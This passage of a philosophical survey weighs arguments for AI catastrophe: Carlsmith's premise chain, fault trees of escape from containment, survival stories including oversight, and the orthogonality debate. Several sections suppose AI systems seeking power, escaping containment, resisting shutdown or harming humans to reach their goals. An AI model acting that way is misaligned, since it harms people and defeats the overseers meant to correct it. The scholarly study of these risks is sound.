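| People can build APS systems at an affordable cost | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Aligned ones are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still seem attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some seek power in unintended ways and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
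| This is an existential catastrophe, meaning it drastically reduces the value of humanity's future | 95% | 5.1% |

No premise in Carlsmith's argument mentions an intelligence explosion, and Carlsmith says APS systems don't have to outperform humans in every field that matters. So refuting Chalmers's premise 3 doesn't refute Carlsmith's argument, though it may weaken it. Carlsmith thinks disempowerment is more likely if AI improves very quickly, because people would have less time to learn from early failures and correct them.

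He gives three warnings about the form of his own argument. It's hard to fully imagine that the earlier premises are true, so people may treat the premises as less connected than they are. The answer may depend too much on the number of premises. And the conclusion could be true even if some premises are false, so the product of the premises' probabilities is only a lower bound on the probability of the conclusion. He would add a percentage point or two for this.

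Carlsmith then tests whether the form matters by rewriting the argument with three premises. He gives 65% to people being able to build APS systems, 35% to the alignment problem and 20% to the catastrophe, which again comes to about 5%. He also restates the premises as claims that things will be fine, and gets about a 95% chance of avoiding catastrophe. He made these results agree, as a consistent reader should, so they don't show what someone who had seen only the short version would conclude. He doubts that the exercise does much to reduce bias, since he was already used to thinking in terms of the six premises.

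The result is also very sensitive to the probability given to each premise. If we raise every probability by ten percentage points, capping the last at 100%, the product is about 13%. If we lower them all by ten points, it's 1.6%. Carlsmith's own low and high estimates give results from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% with his mood. In May 2022, a year after he first made the report public, he raised his overall figure to more than 10%. Small changes to several premises would be enough to produce this seemingly large change of mind.

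The last premise affects the product as much as the first, but it's easy to pay it less attention. Carlsmith says he hadn't thought about his last premise very much. If it were 50% instead of 95%, the product would fall to 2.7%.

He replies to Yudkowsky that compressing an argument into one or two premises can hide the steps it needs. A bias in one method doesn't show that another is better, and some events do require many things to happen.

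### Alternative routes and fault trees

*Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* gives Carlsmith's argument as an example of a conjunctive model, in which several conditions must all hold. In a disjunctive model, any one of several conditions is enough, so the outcome is at least as likely as the most likely condition. Suppose there are three independent routes to human-level AI, each with a 20% chance of success. The chance that all three fail is 0.8³, or about 51%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 49%.

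*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* points out that lists of routes can mislead in the opposite direction from lists of stages. Someone who lists enough routes and slightly overrates each one can make almost anything look likely. The routes may also share a requirement. If all three routes to AI depend on the same breakthrough and nothing else, they succeed or fail together, and the chance that any of them works is 20%, however many we list.

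Psychologists have found that splitting an event into alternatives raises its judged probability. Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, asked students how likely it was that a randomly chosen death had a natural cause. The average answer was 58%. When the students judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, their answers added up to 73%. People also fail to notice missing alternatives. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, showed people a diagram of reasons a car might not start. When the researchers removed several major branches, people should have raised the share they assigned to "all other problems" about sixfold, but they only roughly doubled it. So an author can lower an estimate by adding stages, raise it by adding routes, and leave out routes without many readers noticing.

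A fault tree shows stages and routes together. Engineers use these diagrams to study nuclear power plants, among other things. The accident is at the top, and below it are the events that could cause it, joined by AND gates, where every event has to happen, and OR gates, where one is enough. Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, put six conditions near the top of theirs, all of which have to hold:

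- Self-improving AI can in principle reach superintelligence.
- People create a "seed" AI that can improve itself.
- Attempts to contain it fail.
- Human attempts to give it safe goals fail.
- It doesn't make its own goals safe.
- Nothing deters it from acting unsafely.

Many of the conditions in this chain can be met in more than one way. The seed AI could be a brain emulation, a system with general intelligence, or a specialist that is good at little except AI research. The tree also has six kinds of takeoff, because a takeoff can be fast or slow and can come from more hardware, faster hardware or better software. Barrett and Baum use "intelligence explosion" only for the fast software kind, so a sceptic who refutes it has not ruled out the other five.

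The choice between an AND gate and an OR gate can matter more than the probabilities. If two safeguards each have an independent 50% chance of failing, a disaster that requires both to fail (AND) has a 25% chance, and a disaster that requires only one to fail (OR) has a 75% chance. Barrett and Baum mark some gates "AND/OR?" because nobody knows which is right. They also switch between the two by mistake. They write that containment fails if limits on takeoff fail *or* if containment of the resulting superintelligence fails, then restate this as the AI taking off *and* escaping containment. The mistake could have tripled the answer in a calculation, but it doesn't affect their results because they give no probabilities, considering many of them too uncertain.

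A step in a chain can also be met in more than one way. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) sets out conditions for a superintelligent agent to cause a catastrophe within minutes to a couple of weeks. One is that the agent has the knowledge it needs, either because it already knows enough or because it learns the rest quickly. If there is a 20% chance that it already knows enough, and a 30% chance that it learns the rest quickly if it doesn't, the step has a 20% + 80% × 30% = 44% chance. Someone who treated both as required and multiplied 20% by 30% would get 6%. Luuk draws partly on Kaj Sotala, who has argued that AI could cause a catastrophe in several different ways, so refuting one scenario doesn't remove the risk.

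There is no deep difference between conjunctive and disjunctive events because, as a commenter in *Is an Intelligence Explosion a Disjunctive or Conjunctive Event?* notes, we can rewrite any such claim in either form. If a catastrophe needs six things to go wrong, avoiding it needs only one of them to go right.

### Starting from survival

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), in *AI Survival Stories*, describe four ways humanity could survive AI over the next few thousand years. In a technical plateau, the science proves too hard for anyone to build extremely powerful AI. In a cultural plateau, humanity bans it. In alignment, powerful AI exists but its goals keep it from destroying us. In oversight, we can reliably detect and disable any AI that would destroy us. Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail, so the probability of destruction is the product of each one's chance of failing,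 given that the earlier ones have failed.

| Reader | Chance of each story, in the order above | Chance of destruction |
|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90%, 90%, 90%, 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50%, 50%, 50%, 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10%, 20%, 50%, 40% | 21.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5%, 30%, 20%, 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10%, 10%, 10%, 10% | 65.6% |

The authors think the strong optimist is unreasonably confident and conclude that the risk is at least 5%. Even someone who sees an 80% chance that one of the two plateaus will happen needs more than 75% confidence in alignment or oversight to put the risk below 5%.

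It is easy to make mistakes when multiplying probabilities across several steps. Cappelen and colleagues say that a reader who gives each survival story a 5% to 25% chance should put the risk of destruction between about 24% and 81%. The lower figure should be 32%, because there are four stories and 0.75⁴ is about 0.32; 24% is the result for five. They also say that the optimist rates the chance of survival 6,561 times higher than the pessimist does. In fact, the pessimist's estimate of the chance of destruction is 6,561 times the optimist's, while the optimist's estimate of the chance of survival is only about three times the pessimist's.

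The starting point can greatly change the risk estimate of someone who distrusts speculation. Carlsmith felt that his own argument described "a very specific way things could go", and a sceptic might give each step in a four-step story of destruction only 10%, which makes the risk 0.01%. But the four survival stories are speculative too, and if the same sceptic gives each of them 10%, the risk is 66%. Vredenburgh, a philosopher who replied to the paper, describes the second approach as assuming that powerful AI will destroy humanity and asking what could save it. A general distrust of specific stories therefore supports whichever outcome we assume at the start. The sceptic has to explain why one set of stories is less likely than the other.

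Even consistent beliefs can give different numbers. Suppose someone thinks there is a 5% chance of destruction by the route that Carlsmith describes, a 90% chance of survival by one of the four stories, and a 5% chance of something that neither list includes. The chain of destruction gives 5%. The survival stories give 10%, because they count everything else as destruction. Neither figure is a mistake, since one is a lower bound and the other an upper bound. (Carlsmith's actual figure isn't directly comparable with theirs, because his ends in 2070 and theirs covers thousands of years.)

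The philosopher Leonard Dung made this point about upper bounds and suggested a missing story, in which aligned AI systems restrain misaligned ones. In their reply, Cappelen and colleagues accept that their method gives an upper bound and are willing to add the story. If this story had a 20% chance of coming true after the other four had failed, the pessimist's 66% would fall to 52%. They doubt that other omissions matter much, and compare their list to a list of reasons why a friend might miss a party. If you know the usual reasons, the actual reason is unlikely to be missing from your list. But people know those reasons because they have been to many parties, and nobody has seen a civilisation survive powerful AI.

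The long time limit also adds steps. The paper argues that even if safety usually keeps up with danger, enough risky periods over thousands of years would probably destroy us. If oversight has a 99.9% chance of working each year, and the years are independent, it has only a 5% chance of lasting 3,000 years. But a system that had already worked for 500 years would probably be more reliable than that. Treating the years as independent repeats Silver's mistake, though here it makes survival look too unlikely.

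### The first-step fallacy

It's also possible to make the opposite mistake to Silver's and learn too much from the early stages. In the 1960s the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel (Maya's father) accused AI researchers of a first-step fallacy, which is to treat an early success as progress along a continuous path to the final goal. Hubert Dreyfus's *A History of First Step Fallacies* (2012) revived the charge against believers in a singularity. Dreyfus wrote that climbing a hill gives no assurance of reaching the sky by going on. His brother Stuart made the same point by saying that the first monkey to climb a tree could have claimed to be making progress towards the Moon.

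The monkey's climb is no evidence about reaching the Moon because the monkey would have succeeded whether or not anyone could get there. An early success is evidence that the path continues if the success is more likely when the path continues than when it doesn't, and the ratio of those two probabilities determines how strong the evidence is. Knowing what remains to be done helps even more. Rocket engineers in the 1940s were also far from the Moon, but they could calculate the speed a rocket would need and compare it with the speed of the rockets they had, whereas nobody can do that calculation for AI++.

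People can also make the accusation too quickly, as an example from Bar-Hillel's own field shows. In 1960 he argued that no program would correctly translate "the box was in the pen" when "pen" meant a child's playpen, because the program would need general knowledge about the sizes of things. Today's language models translate such sentences easily. He was right that the early translation programs weren't on a continuous path to this result, since later systems used very different methods. But it would have been wrong to conclude that machines would never succeed.

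Cappelen and colleagues argue that people are well on the way to human-level AI, partly because "scaling laws" have predicted how much more accurate language models become with more computing power. This is better evidence than the monkey's climb because it's a measured trend that has continued over many steps. But the trend is only in accuracy, so it doesn't refute critics who reply that planning won't come from scaling and that developers will run out of human data. It also bears mainly on Chalmers's first premise. If AI arrives by a method that developers can keep improving, that is evidence for AI+ too, but much weaker evidence that AI+ would lead to AI++.

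### Danaher's three theses

People most often treat support for one step as support for another when they move from an intelligence explosion to a disaster. John Danaher's *The Singularity Overview and Framework* separates three theses. The explosion thesis is that there will be an intelligence explosion. The unfriendliness thesis is that any AI+ or AI++ is highly likely to have goals opposed to ours or to act against our goals. The inevitability thesis is that the creation of an unfriendly AI+ is unavoidable. The disaster he has in mind requires all three, although AI+ might be enough in place of an explosion.

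Each thesis needs its own kind of evidence. A high value of *r* would support the explosion thesis, but it wouldn't show what goals the resulting machines would have. The main arguments for unfriendliness are that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal, and that human values are hard to specify. Both could be true even if AI never passed the human level. *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid* examines an argument that combines the claim about intelligence and goals with a claim about superintelligence. Such an argument is valid only if "intelligence" means the same thing in both claims. Inevitability depends on politics and incentives, so neither computer science nor the theory of goals can settle it.

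Danaher gives AI+ a probability of about 75% but declines to give one for an intelligence explosion. He thinks it more likely than not that a highly competent AI+ would have goals opposed to ours. If we take that to mean 60%, the chance of an AI+ with such goals is about 45%, without accounting for the chance that someone could prevent or contain it.

Danaher is most pessimistic about inevitability, and his reason shows how easily support for one thesis can be mistaken for support for another. He argues that people will probably create a technology if it is feasible, brings a strategic advantage and rewards those who build it. This is a good reason to expect AI+, but the thesis is about *unfriendly* AI+. The same incentives might lead people to build friendly AI+, since a machine that works against its owners gives them no advantage. Danaher lists this possibility, which he calls AI husbandry.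 To support the inevitability thesis, he would need a further argument that people can't make AI+ friendly or won't take the trouble. He might be able to base one on competition between companies or countries.

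## Objections from the philosophy of mind

Many philosophers of mind would give AI+ a much lower probability than Danaher does, because they doubt that a machine can think. If they mean that no machine will ever do what people can do, then Chalmers's equivalence premise is false and his later premises have nothing to apply to. But if they mean only that a machine would have no inner life, even if it could do everything people can, all three premises could still be true. Other critics question what advocates mean by "intelligence", which mostly affects premise 3 or the step from an intelligence explosion to a disaster.

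### Gödel's theorem

The best-known argument that machines can't match us starts from a theorem Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 about formal systems, which are fixed sets of axioms and rules that a computer could apply. For any such system M that includes basic arithmetic, Gödel showed how to write an arithmetical sentence, G(M), that in effect means "M cannot prove this sentence". If M proved G(M), it would have proved something false. So if M proves only truths, it can't prove G(M), and G(M) is therefore true.

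Lucas used this in 1961 to argue that the mind isn't a machine, and Penrose later developed the argument. In *Mind, Mechanism, and Materialism* (2025), a recent defence, it runs roughly as follows:

1. Suppose that some program M captures everything a human mathematician could ever prove.
2. By Gödel's theorem, there is a true sentence G(M) that M can't prove.
3. Human mathematicians can see that G(M) is true.
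4. Therefore M doesn't capture everything they could prove. Since M could be any program, the mind isn't a program.

The trouble is in step 3. To know that G(M) is true, we must know that M is consistent, meaning that it never contradicts itself. Consistency is easy to accept for a short list of axioms, but a program that captured all of human mathematical ability would be enormously long, and probably nobody could check it. We can prove that *if* M is consistent, G(M) is true, but M can prove that too. So people may be machines that can't verify their own consistency.

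Even if the Gödelian argument worked, it wouldn't show that people are better than machines at designing machines. A machine M can't prove its own Gödel sentence, G(M), but another program can, simply by having G(M) as an axiom. A machine with this limitation might still design better chips than any engineer, and Good's loop, in which machines design better machines, needs design ability. The version of Chalmers's argument that uses programming ability in place of intelligence would probably survive the objection.

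Chalmers replies to Penrose that if the brain relies on quantum processes, AI builders could use them too. This keeps human-level AI possible but makes it much harder to defend the claim that it will arrive "before long". Researchers would first have to find these processes and then learn to build with them, and decades of progress with ordinary chips might not have brought them any closer.

Rapaport (2022), in *Will AI Succeed?*, takes the "yes" side of a planned debate with Bringsjord. He argues that computability is a mathematical notion, so only a mathematical or logical argument could prove that some part of thought isn't computable. Mathematicians accept such proofs about other things. The standard example is Alan Turing's proof that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to tell, for every program, whether it will ever stop. No argument about the mind has won similar acceptance.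 Rapaport isn't neutral, but if Lucas's argument were a proof, mathematicians would probably have accepted it by now.

Other critics argue from the brain's complexity. In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argue that nobody can perfectly model a system as complex as the one behind human thought. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, replies that they show only that this is impossible in practice with today's mathematics. That is a good reply to a claim about what is possible in principle, but premise 1 has a time limit, so a practical obstacle that lasted for centuries would also refute it. To refute the premise this way, Landgrebe and Smith would have to show that nobody will find suitable mathematics in that time and that human-level AI needs a perfect model of the brain, which machine learning doesn't attempt to build.

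### Bringsjord's argument about super-Turing machines

Bringsjord, in his commentary on Chalmers, ranked machines by what they can compute. A Turing-level machine can compute whatever an ordinary computer could if it had unlimited time and memory. A super-Turing machine could do more, such as solve the halting problem. As Chalmers reports it, Bringsjord's main argument is that a Turing-level machine can never create a super-Turing one, so if AI starts at the Turing level, no series of designers will reach AI++, and at least one of the premises must be false. Bringsjord also argued that people are super-Turing while AI is limited to the Turing level, so AI can't even match us, which would refute premise 1.

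Chalmers makes two replies to each argument. Against the main one, he points out that a system's intelligence depends on more than its class of machine. If people are Turing-level, then mice, apes and Einstein all belong to the same class, and Bringsjord gives no reason to think that any human is near the top of it. That leaves plenty of room for an AI++ that is still Turing-level. Chalmers also doubts that a Turing-level machine could never create a super-Turing one. The mathematics rules this out only for a machine limited to its internal resources and digital inputs and outputs. If nature contains processes that no computer can imitate, a Turing-level machine could send out ordinary instructions that lead to the assembly of a device that uses those processes.

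Chalmers sees little reason to believe that people are super-Turing. Bringsjord doesn't argue for the claim in the commentary, and elsewhere he relies on Gödel's theorem to support it. If people are super-Turing, natural processes in the brain presumably make them so, and engineers might be able to use those processes in an AI.

The point about mice and Einstein is the best of these replies, but it assumes that people are Turing-level. If they aren't, an AI++ would presumably have to be super-Turing too. Chalmers would then need someone to find and use as yet unidentified physical processes, and the time limits would again be a problem. But Bringsjord's case for super-Turing people is no stronger than Lucas's argument, because it depends on the same theorem.

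### Dreyfus on human skill

Dreyfus's main objection to AI is about skill. A beginner at chess or driving follows rules, but an expert sees what the situation calls for and responds, often without being able to state any rule. Early AI programs consisted largely of explicit rules and facts about the world. Dreyfus thought these programs would never capture expertise, however many rules programmers added, because expertise doesn't consist of following rules.

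Chalmers replies that even if Dreyfus is right, the brain could still be another kind of mechanical system. It might work more like a neural network, which learns from examples by adjusting the strengths of many connections. If so, engineers can build systems like it.

The history of AI since then supports both of them. Conitzer (2016), in *Philosophy in the Face of Artificial Intelligence*, notes that the methods that beat human champions at chess were largely ineffective at Go. AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, relied on deep learning, which uses large neural networks. Most AI researchers had dismissed this approach until a few persistent ones got impressive results with it. Dreyfus was right that explicit rules were a poor way to capture this kind of skill. But AlphaGo ran on ordinary computers, which do follow rules exactly. Those rules were for arithmetic, and nobody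 had to write down what an expert knows about good moves.

Dreyfus's objection applies to a method that AI has largely moved away from, so it doesn't refute premise 1. It may even support premise 2, since people can usually improve a learning method more easily than a long list of hand-written rules. A defender of Dreyfus could reply that Go is a closed game, and that the hard part of human skill is knowing what matters when anything might. To deny premise 1 on these grounds, the defender has to name real situations in which learning systems will keep failing.

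### Behaviour without a mind

In his Chinese Room argument, Searle claimed that running the right program is not enough for understanding. He imagined someone who knows no Chinese sitting in a room with a manual. People outside slip Chinese characters under the door, and the person inside follows the manual to draw other characters and slip them back. The manual is so good that the people outside think they are dealing with a Chinese speaker. Searle argued that the person inside understands no Chinese, and that a computer is in the same position, since it also just manipulates symbols according to instructions.

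In the Chinese room example, the room's answers are by assumption as good as a Chinese speaker's. If they were worse, it would be no surprise that the room lacked understanding, and we would learn nothing from the example. So it gives no reason to expect that machines will fail to do what people do.

Block's example removes even the step-by-step reasoning. He imagined a machine that stores every sensible conversation of a certain length and finds each reply by looking it up. It would do as well as a person in any conversation of that length, but it seems wrong to call it intelligent, because whoever compiled the table did all the thinking. (His suggestion that human intelligence is a "bag of tricks" is a separate objection, and one that does bear on premise 3.)

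Chalmers can set both objections aside because he measures intelligence by what a system does and would do. Searle and Block could therefore be right about the mind without refuting any premise of his argument. In practice, many AI researchers also set such objections aside. Conitzer says that AI courses typically spend a little time on puzzles such as the Chinese Room and then move on to building programs.

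Block's machine does pose a problem for anyone who ignores what happens inside a system altogether. A lookup table can't contain the design of an AI++ unless someone or something has already worked it out, and Good's loop requires machines that can produce new designs. So how a machine produces its outputs matters for premise 3, even if we only care about the outputs.

### What the behavioural definition leaves open

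Given the definition, we can't draw any conclusion about consciousness from the argument. Chalmers separately holds that a system in our world that duplicated both our outputs and our internal computational structure would also duplicate the important parts of our mental life. This view covers an accurate brain emulation, but not an AI++ produced by machine learning, which probably wouldn't share our internal structure. Someone could therefore accept Chalmers's whole case for superintelligence and his view of emulations, and still think that superintelligent machines would experience nothing.

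Chalmers's exchange with the philosopher Daniel Dennett shows how easily a discussion of superintelligence can turn into one about consciousness, even though their disagreement doesn't affect the probability of AI++. *Chalmers' Singularity* (2012), a blog post about the symposium, quotes Dennett calling the paper remarkable "in ways that many readers may not appreciate", and Chalmers says that Dennett read it as a mystery story that was really about consciousness. Chalmers thinks that consciousness is a further fact, meaning that a complete physical description of a brain would still leave open whether it is conscious. He also thinks that if surgeons gradually replaced someone's neurons with working artificial ones, the person would stay conscious. Dennett argued that this second view should have led Chalmers to give up the idea that consciousness is a further fact. Chalmers answered that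 the replacement case shows only that brains and equivalent machines are on a par, so if a physical description leaves consciousness unexplained in a brain, it leaves it equally unexplained in the machine.

Defining intelligence by a machine's outputs also leaves open what a superintelligence would aim at. A chess program has a goal in the behavioural sense that it acts as if it wants to win, whether or not it wants anything. So a critic who is sure that machines have no minds can't conclude that they would be harmless. But we can't infer from this definition whether an intelligent machine would try to build a more intelligent successor. This matters because Chalmers counts disinclination to do so as a possible defeater of the argument for an intelligence explosion.

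Awret describes Chalmers's distinction between two views of how a system's values relate to its intelligence. On the Humean view, named after David Hume, values are largely independent of intelligence, while on the Kantian view, reasoning can revise them. Awret reports that Chalmers and most AI researchers lean towards the Humean view.

### Understanding, bodies and human measures

Three of the commentators thought advocates leave out something essential to intelligence. Greenfield thought it was understanding, Heylighen thought it was having a body, and the psychiatrist Chris Nunn thought it was culture.

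Greenfield, a neuroscientist, offered her commentary as a reality check. According to Awret, she argued that the brain isn't computational, and that replacing neurons one by one makes sense as an idea but is meaningless and unhelpful in reality. She also thought consciousness is crucial for values, understanding and wisdom.

Chalmers replies that his argument doesn't require intelligence to be information-processing. We can replace "intelligence" with "understanding" throughout. An emulated brain would have human-level understanding, people could extend it, and systems with greater understanding could create systems with greater understanding still.

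That reply overlooks an ambiguity in "understanding". If understanding is an ability, such as explaining a theory and applying it to a new case, the replacement works about as well as the original argument, though someone still has to defend the proportionality thesis for understanding. If it is something inner that Searle's room lacks, Chalmers can no longer appeal to behaviour. To defend premise 1, he needs his further view that a system with our internal structure would have our mental life, and that view doesn't cover later machines with a different structure. But this doesn't help Greenfield much, since a world with machines that do everything understanding enables us to do would still contain superintelligence in Chalmers's sense.

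Heylighen holds that the brain doesn't simply process symbols and is inseparable from its surroundings. He also thinks an AI confined to a virtual world would be much less capable, because nobody could simulate senses that evolution has refined over hundreds of millions of years. Chalmers answers that if bodies and culture are crucial, we can build them in. An AI could have a robot body and live among other intelligent systems, or researchers could emulate the brain's surroundings along with the brain. Heylighen also suggests that a lack of values might slow an explosion until it levels off. Chalmers replies that Heylighen's only reason is that values need a rich environment, which an AI could have.

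These answers leave human-level AI possible, but embodiment could still slow the improvement of later generations. A machine that learns through a physical body has to wait for physical processes, and faster chips won't make metal cool or plants grow any sooner. If an AI must learn most of what it needs this way, Chalmers has less reason to say that AI++ will come "soon after" AI+. The objection has little force if the AI can learn most of it from simulations or existing records instead. Heylighen's point may therefore count more against premise 3 than against premise 1.

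Aleksander raised a related worry, arguing that to design something more intelligent than a human, you would need complete knowledge of yourself and a complete psychology of thought. Chalmers replied that brute-force emulation could come first and theory later, and that machine learning and artificial evolution might reach intelligence by a different route from ours. His reply seems right, since AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol at Go even though its developers had no complete theory of how he thinks.

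According to Chalmers, Dennett's only concrete objection to the argument itself is that any measure of intelligence people devise will be so human-centred that it distorts what it is supposed to measure. Chalmers replies that a human-centred measure would at least capture something we care about, so the conclusion would be very significant if the argument were sound. He adds that the argument may also work with a less human-centred measure.

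The first part of this reply shows why the conclusion would matter, but doesn't make it more likely. The proportionality thesis has to hold on whatever measure we choose. Suppose the measure gives a lot of weight to conversation, because people value it. A machine could then become much more "intelligent" without getting much better at designing machines, and premise 3 would fail on that measure. Dennett gives no reason to think that every measure has this problem, so he hasn't refuted the premise, but he has given its defenders a reason to choose a measure closely tied to design.

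### Two senses of "intelligence"

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, make a different charge about the word. They examine the move from superintelligence to the danger of human extinction, and reconstruct it, in slightly altered wording, as:

1. We could realistically get superintelligent AI, and humans wouldn't be able to control it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
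3. Therefore, superintelligent AI poses an existential risk for humanity.

Nick Bostrom called premise 2 the orthogonality thesis. Müller and Cannon think that both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each, which would make the argument invalid. In premise 1 it means *general* intelligence, the whole range of human mental abilities and more. In premise 2 it means *instrumental* intelligence, the ability to find good ways of reaching whatever goal one has.

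They then try to repair the argument by using one sense of "intelligence" throughout. They find the second premise hard to believe if both premises are about general intelligence. People reflect on their goals, including on ethical grounds, and sometimes change them. A system that far exceeds us in almost every mental ability should be able to do the same.

If both premises are about instrumental intelligence, Müller and Cannon doubt the first. Game-playing programs such as AlphaZero already have superhuman instrumental intelligence and are no threat to humanity, because they operate only within the game. To become dangerous, a program would have to consider things outside the game, such as the fact that it can't win if someone turns it off. Müller and Cannon contrast a foot soldier, who finds ways to carry out orders, with a general, who keeps asking what the problem is and may decide to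 lose one battle to win the war. A machine that can widen its view like the general has more than instrumental intelligence. They ask why it would stop short of considering whether its goal is worth having.

Müller and Cannon imagine a system called AlphaGo+++. Advocates of the superintelligence argument suppose that it could think of robbing a bank to bribe its opponent, or of killing all humans to improve its chances of winning. But they don't suppose that it could think that some things are more important than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon find this limit arbitrary.

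### Häggström's reply

In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Häggström (2021) replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. He agrees that a superintelligence could think about its goals but denies that it would usually change them.

Suppose that a machine's only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, and something prompts it to consider whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal. To compare the two, it needs a standard, and because it hasn't changed its goal yet, that standard is still the number of paperclips. Switching would normally mean fewer paperclips, so it keeps its goal. It would switch if doing so led to more paperclips, for example if a more powerful machine promised to make 10¹⁷ paperclips in return and threatened to destroy every paperclip otherwise.

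Häggström also distinguishes two senses in which a thought can be accessible to a machine. A superintelligence can *consider* whether killing all humans is bad, but whether it will *conclude* that it is bad depends on whether the claim is true by its standards. More intelligence makes it harder to conclude that the Moon is made of green cheese, because that is false. Similarly, a machine that values only victories at Go would assign zero value to killing all humans if this didn't affect its results, so it would not conclude that the killing is bad.

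But this assumes that "bad" has no meaning beyond the machine's own goal. Häggström accepts that his case would fail if three disputed claims in moral philosophy were all true: that objective moral truths exist, that any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and that any such agent that knows them will act on them. Even then, we might not be safe, because if objective morality required maximising pleasure, a machine that followed it might replace us with something that produces pleasure more efficiently. Häggström also admits that his defence of stable goals is a bit circular, since it assumes that such goals are possible.

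Häggström has the stronger argument in this exchange. The orthogonality thesis is that intelligence and goals *can* be combined in almost any way. People sometimes revise their goals, which shows that a generally intelligent agent can do so, but not that every such agent must, or that the revised goals will be good. Häggström doesn't need his claim that all intelligence is instrumental. It is enough that a system can be excellent at ethical reasoning without being motivated by it.

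His paperclip reasoning has a gap too, because it applies only to a machine with a definite final goal. Häggström thinks people change their goals partly because they are confused about what they want, and he leaves open whether they have final goals at all. A machine that learned its goals from examples might be just as confused, and its goals could then drift, for better or worse.

The remaining argument is also weaker than it first looks. Its conclusion is that superintelligent AI poses a risk, which Häggström takes to mean only that the probability of catastrophe is above zero. He estimates that probability at around 10% over the next hundred years, but he bases the estimate on a book-length case, not on this argument. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* describes how advocates can go wrong by defending the claim that a hostile superintelligence is possible and then relying on the stronger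 claim that it is likely. This is also a change of meaning, and Häggström's reply doesn't justify it.

### What would the machine fail to do?

When someone objects that a machine could never really think, we can ask which task they expect it to fail at. A critic who says that computers understand nothing, but can't name anything computers will fail to do, denies only that computers have minds. That critic can accept every premise of the argument if "intelligence" is used in Chalmers's sense.

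A critic who does name a task that machines will never do makes a claim that can be tested. Yehoshua Bar-Hillel did this with his sentence about the box and the pen, and we know he was wrong because he was so specific. To stop Good's loop, the task must also be one that designing machines requires. If machines never learned to comfort a grieving friend, they would fall short of people in one important way, and someone might fairly say that premise 1 was false. But they could still design better machines, which would design better ones in turn.

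Müller and Cannon accept that superintelligence is a realistic prospect and ask what it would do with its abilities. Their objection doesn't depend on machines lacking minds or being unable to do some particular task. It therefore bears on Danaher's unfriendliness thesis, and someone fully convinced by it has as much reason as before to expect an intelligence explosion.

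## Objections from the philosophy of technology

Philosophers of technology often criticise the debate about superintelligence rather than the premises of the argument for it. They accuse participants of treating a remote possibility as a fact and of drawing attention away from more pressing problems. Some also say that people believe in superintelligence for bad reasons, such as religious longing or commercial interest. An intelligence explosion could happen even if all these accusations were fair, but the accusations are still relevant to how much time the argument deserves and how far to trust the people who promote it.

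### "If and then"

In the mid-2000s, ethicists were debating how nanotechnology might give people much longer lives and more powerful minds. Nordmann (2007), in *If and Then*, accused many of them of introducing a technology as merely possible in the "if" half of a sentence, then treating it in the "then" half as something that is coming and demands a response now.

One of his examples is about ageing. It's reasonable to say that if we could ever stop people ageing, we would have to ask whether withholding the treatment amounted to murder. The shortened version omits both the "if" and the question of whether the research could work, so anyone who doubts that research can stop ageing within some relevant period counts as already complicit in murder.

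Writers often drop the "if" from a conditional claim by extending a trend. In 2002, paralysed patients could send 2 bits a minute through a brain-computer interface. By 2006 they could send 40, or about five letters. According to the minutes of a workshop, the speed of natural speech might be possible by 2020 at a similar rate of progress. Nordmann objects that learning to control a device by concentrating isn't an early stage of transmitting thoughts, so there was no such trend to extend. This mistake is close to the first-step fallacy.

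Writers can also treat a conditional claim as unconditional by confusing what is physically possible with what people can build. This is the weak point in Chalmers's argument about brain emulation, which depends on our being able to emulate a brain "before long".

Nordmann contrasts this with the response to global warming. People first satisfied themselves that the trend was real or at least highly plausible, then looked for ways to slow it, and nobody called for an ethics of life under water. By this standard, the right response to Good's argument is to find out whether its premises are true, as Thorstad and the economists who model returns to research have tried to do. The critique applies to people who skip that work and go straight to asking what a superintelligence would want.

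He also argues that we can't judge a future in which people have changed, because we don't know which values to judge it by. This may be a problem for the ethics of enhancement, but it's less of a problem for the ethics of disasters, since we can object to human extinction without knowing what our descendants would have valued.

Nordmann attacked the singularity directly in a magazine article, *Singular Simplicity* (2008), whose subtitle calls the story "sweeping, dramatic, simple--and wrong". The Foresight Institute's blog post *What Singularity?* quotes him as saying that he was born in 1956 and had seen less technological progress than his parents, let alone his grandparents. If he is right, that is evidence against the loosest kind of singularity, in which all technology keeps speeding up. But Good's loop doesn't require technology in general to speed up before the first machine that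 can design a better one.

### One passage, sentence by sentence

Nordmann's example about AI is a passage by Nick Bostrom from 2006. In paraphrase, it reads:

1. It is at least as unwarranted to assume that AI is impossible, or thousands of years away, as to assume the opposite.
2. Anyone who describes the world of 2050 without human-level AI is making a big assumption, which could well be false.
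3. It is therefore important to consider the possibility that people will build intelligent machines within 50 years.

Nordmann thinks Bostrom infers equal probability from a lack of certainty. Sentence 1 comes closest to this, since it treats two assumptions alike without giving evidence for either. But two assumptions can both be unwarranted without being equally likely. We shouldn't assume that a die will land on six, or that it won't, even though not landing on six is five times as likely.

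Sentence 2 is the one that needs evidence, because "could well be false" is a claim about probability and nothing in the passage supports it. A description of 2050 without contact with aliens also makes an assumption, but few people would say that assumption could well be false. Bostrom needs a reason that applies to AI and not to aliens, and Chalmers's arguments for the equivalence premise are meant to provide one.

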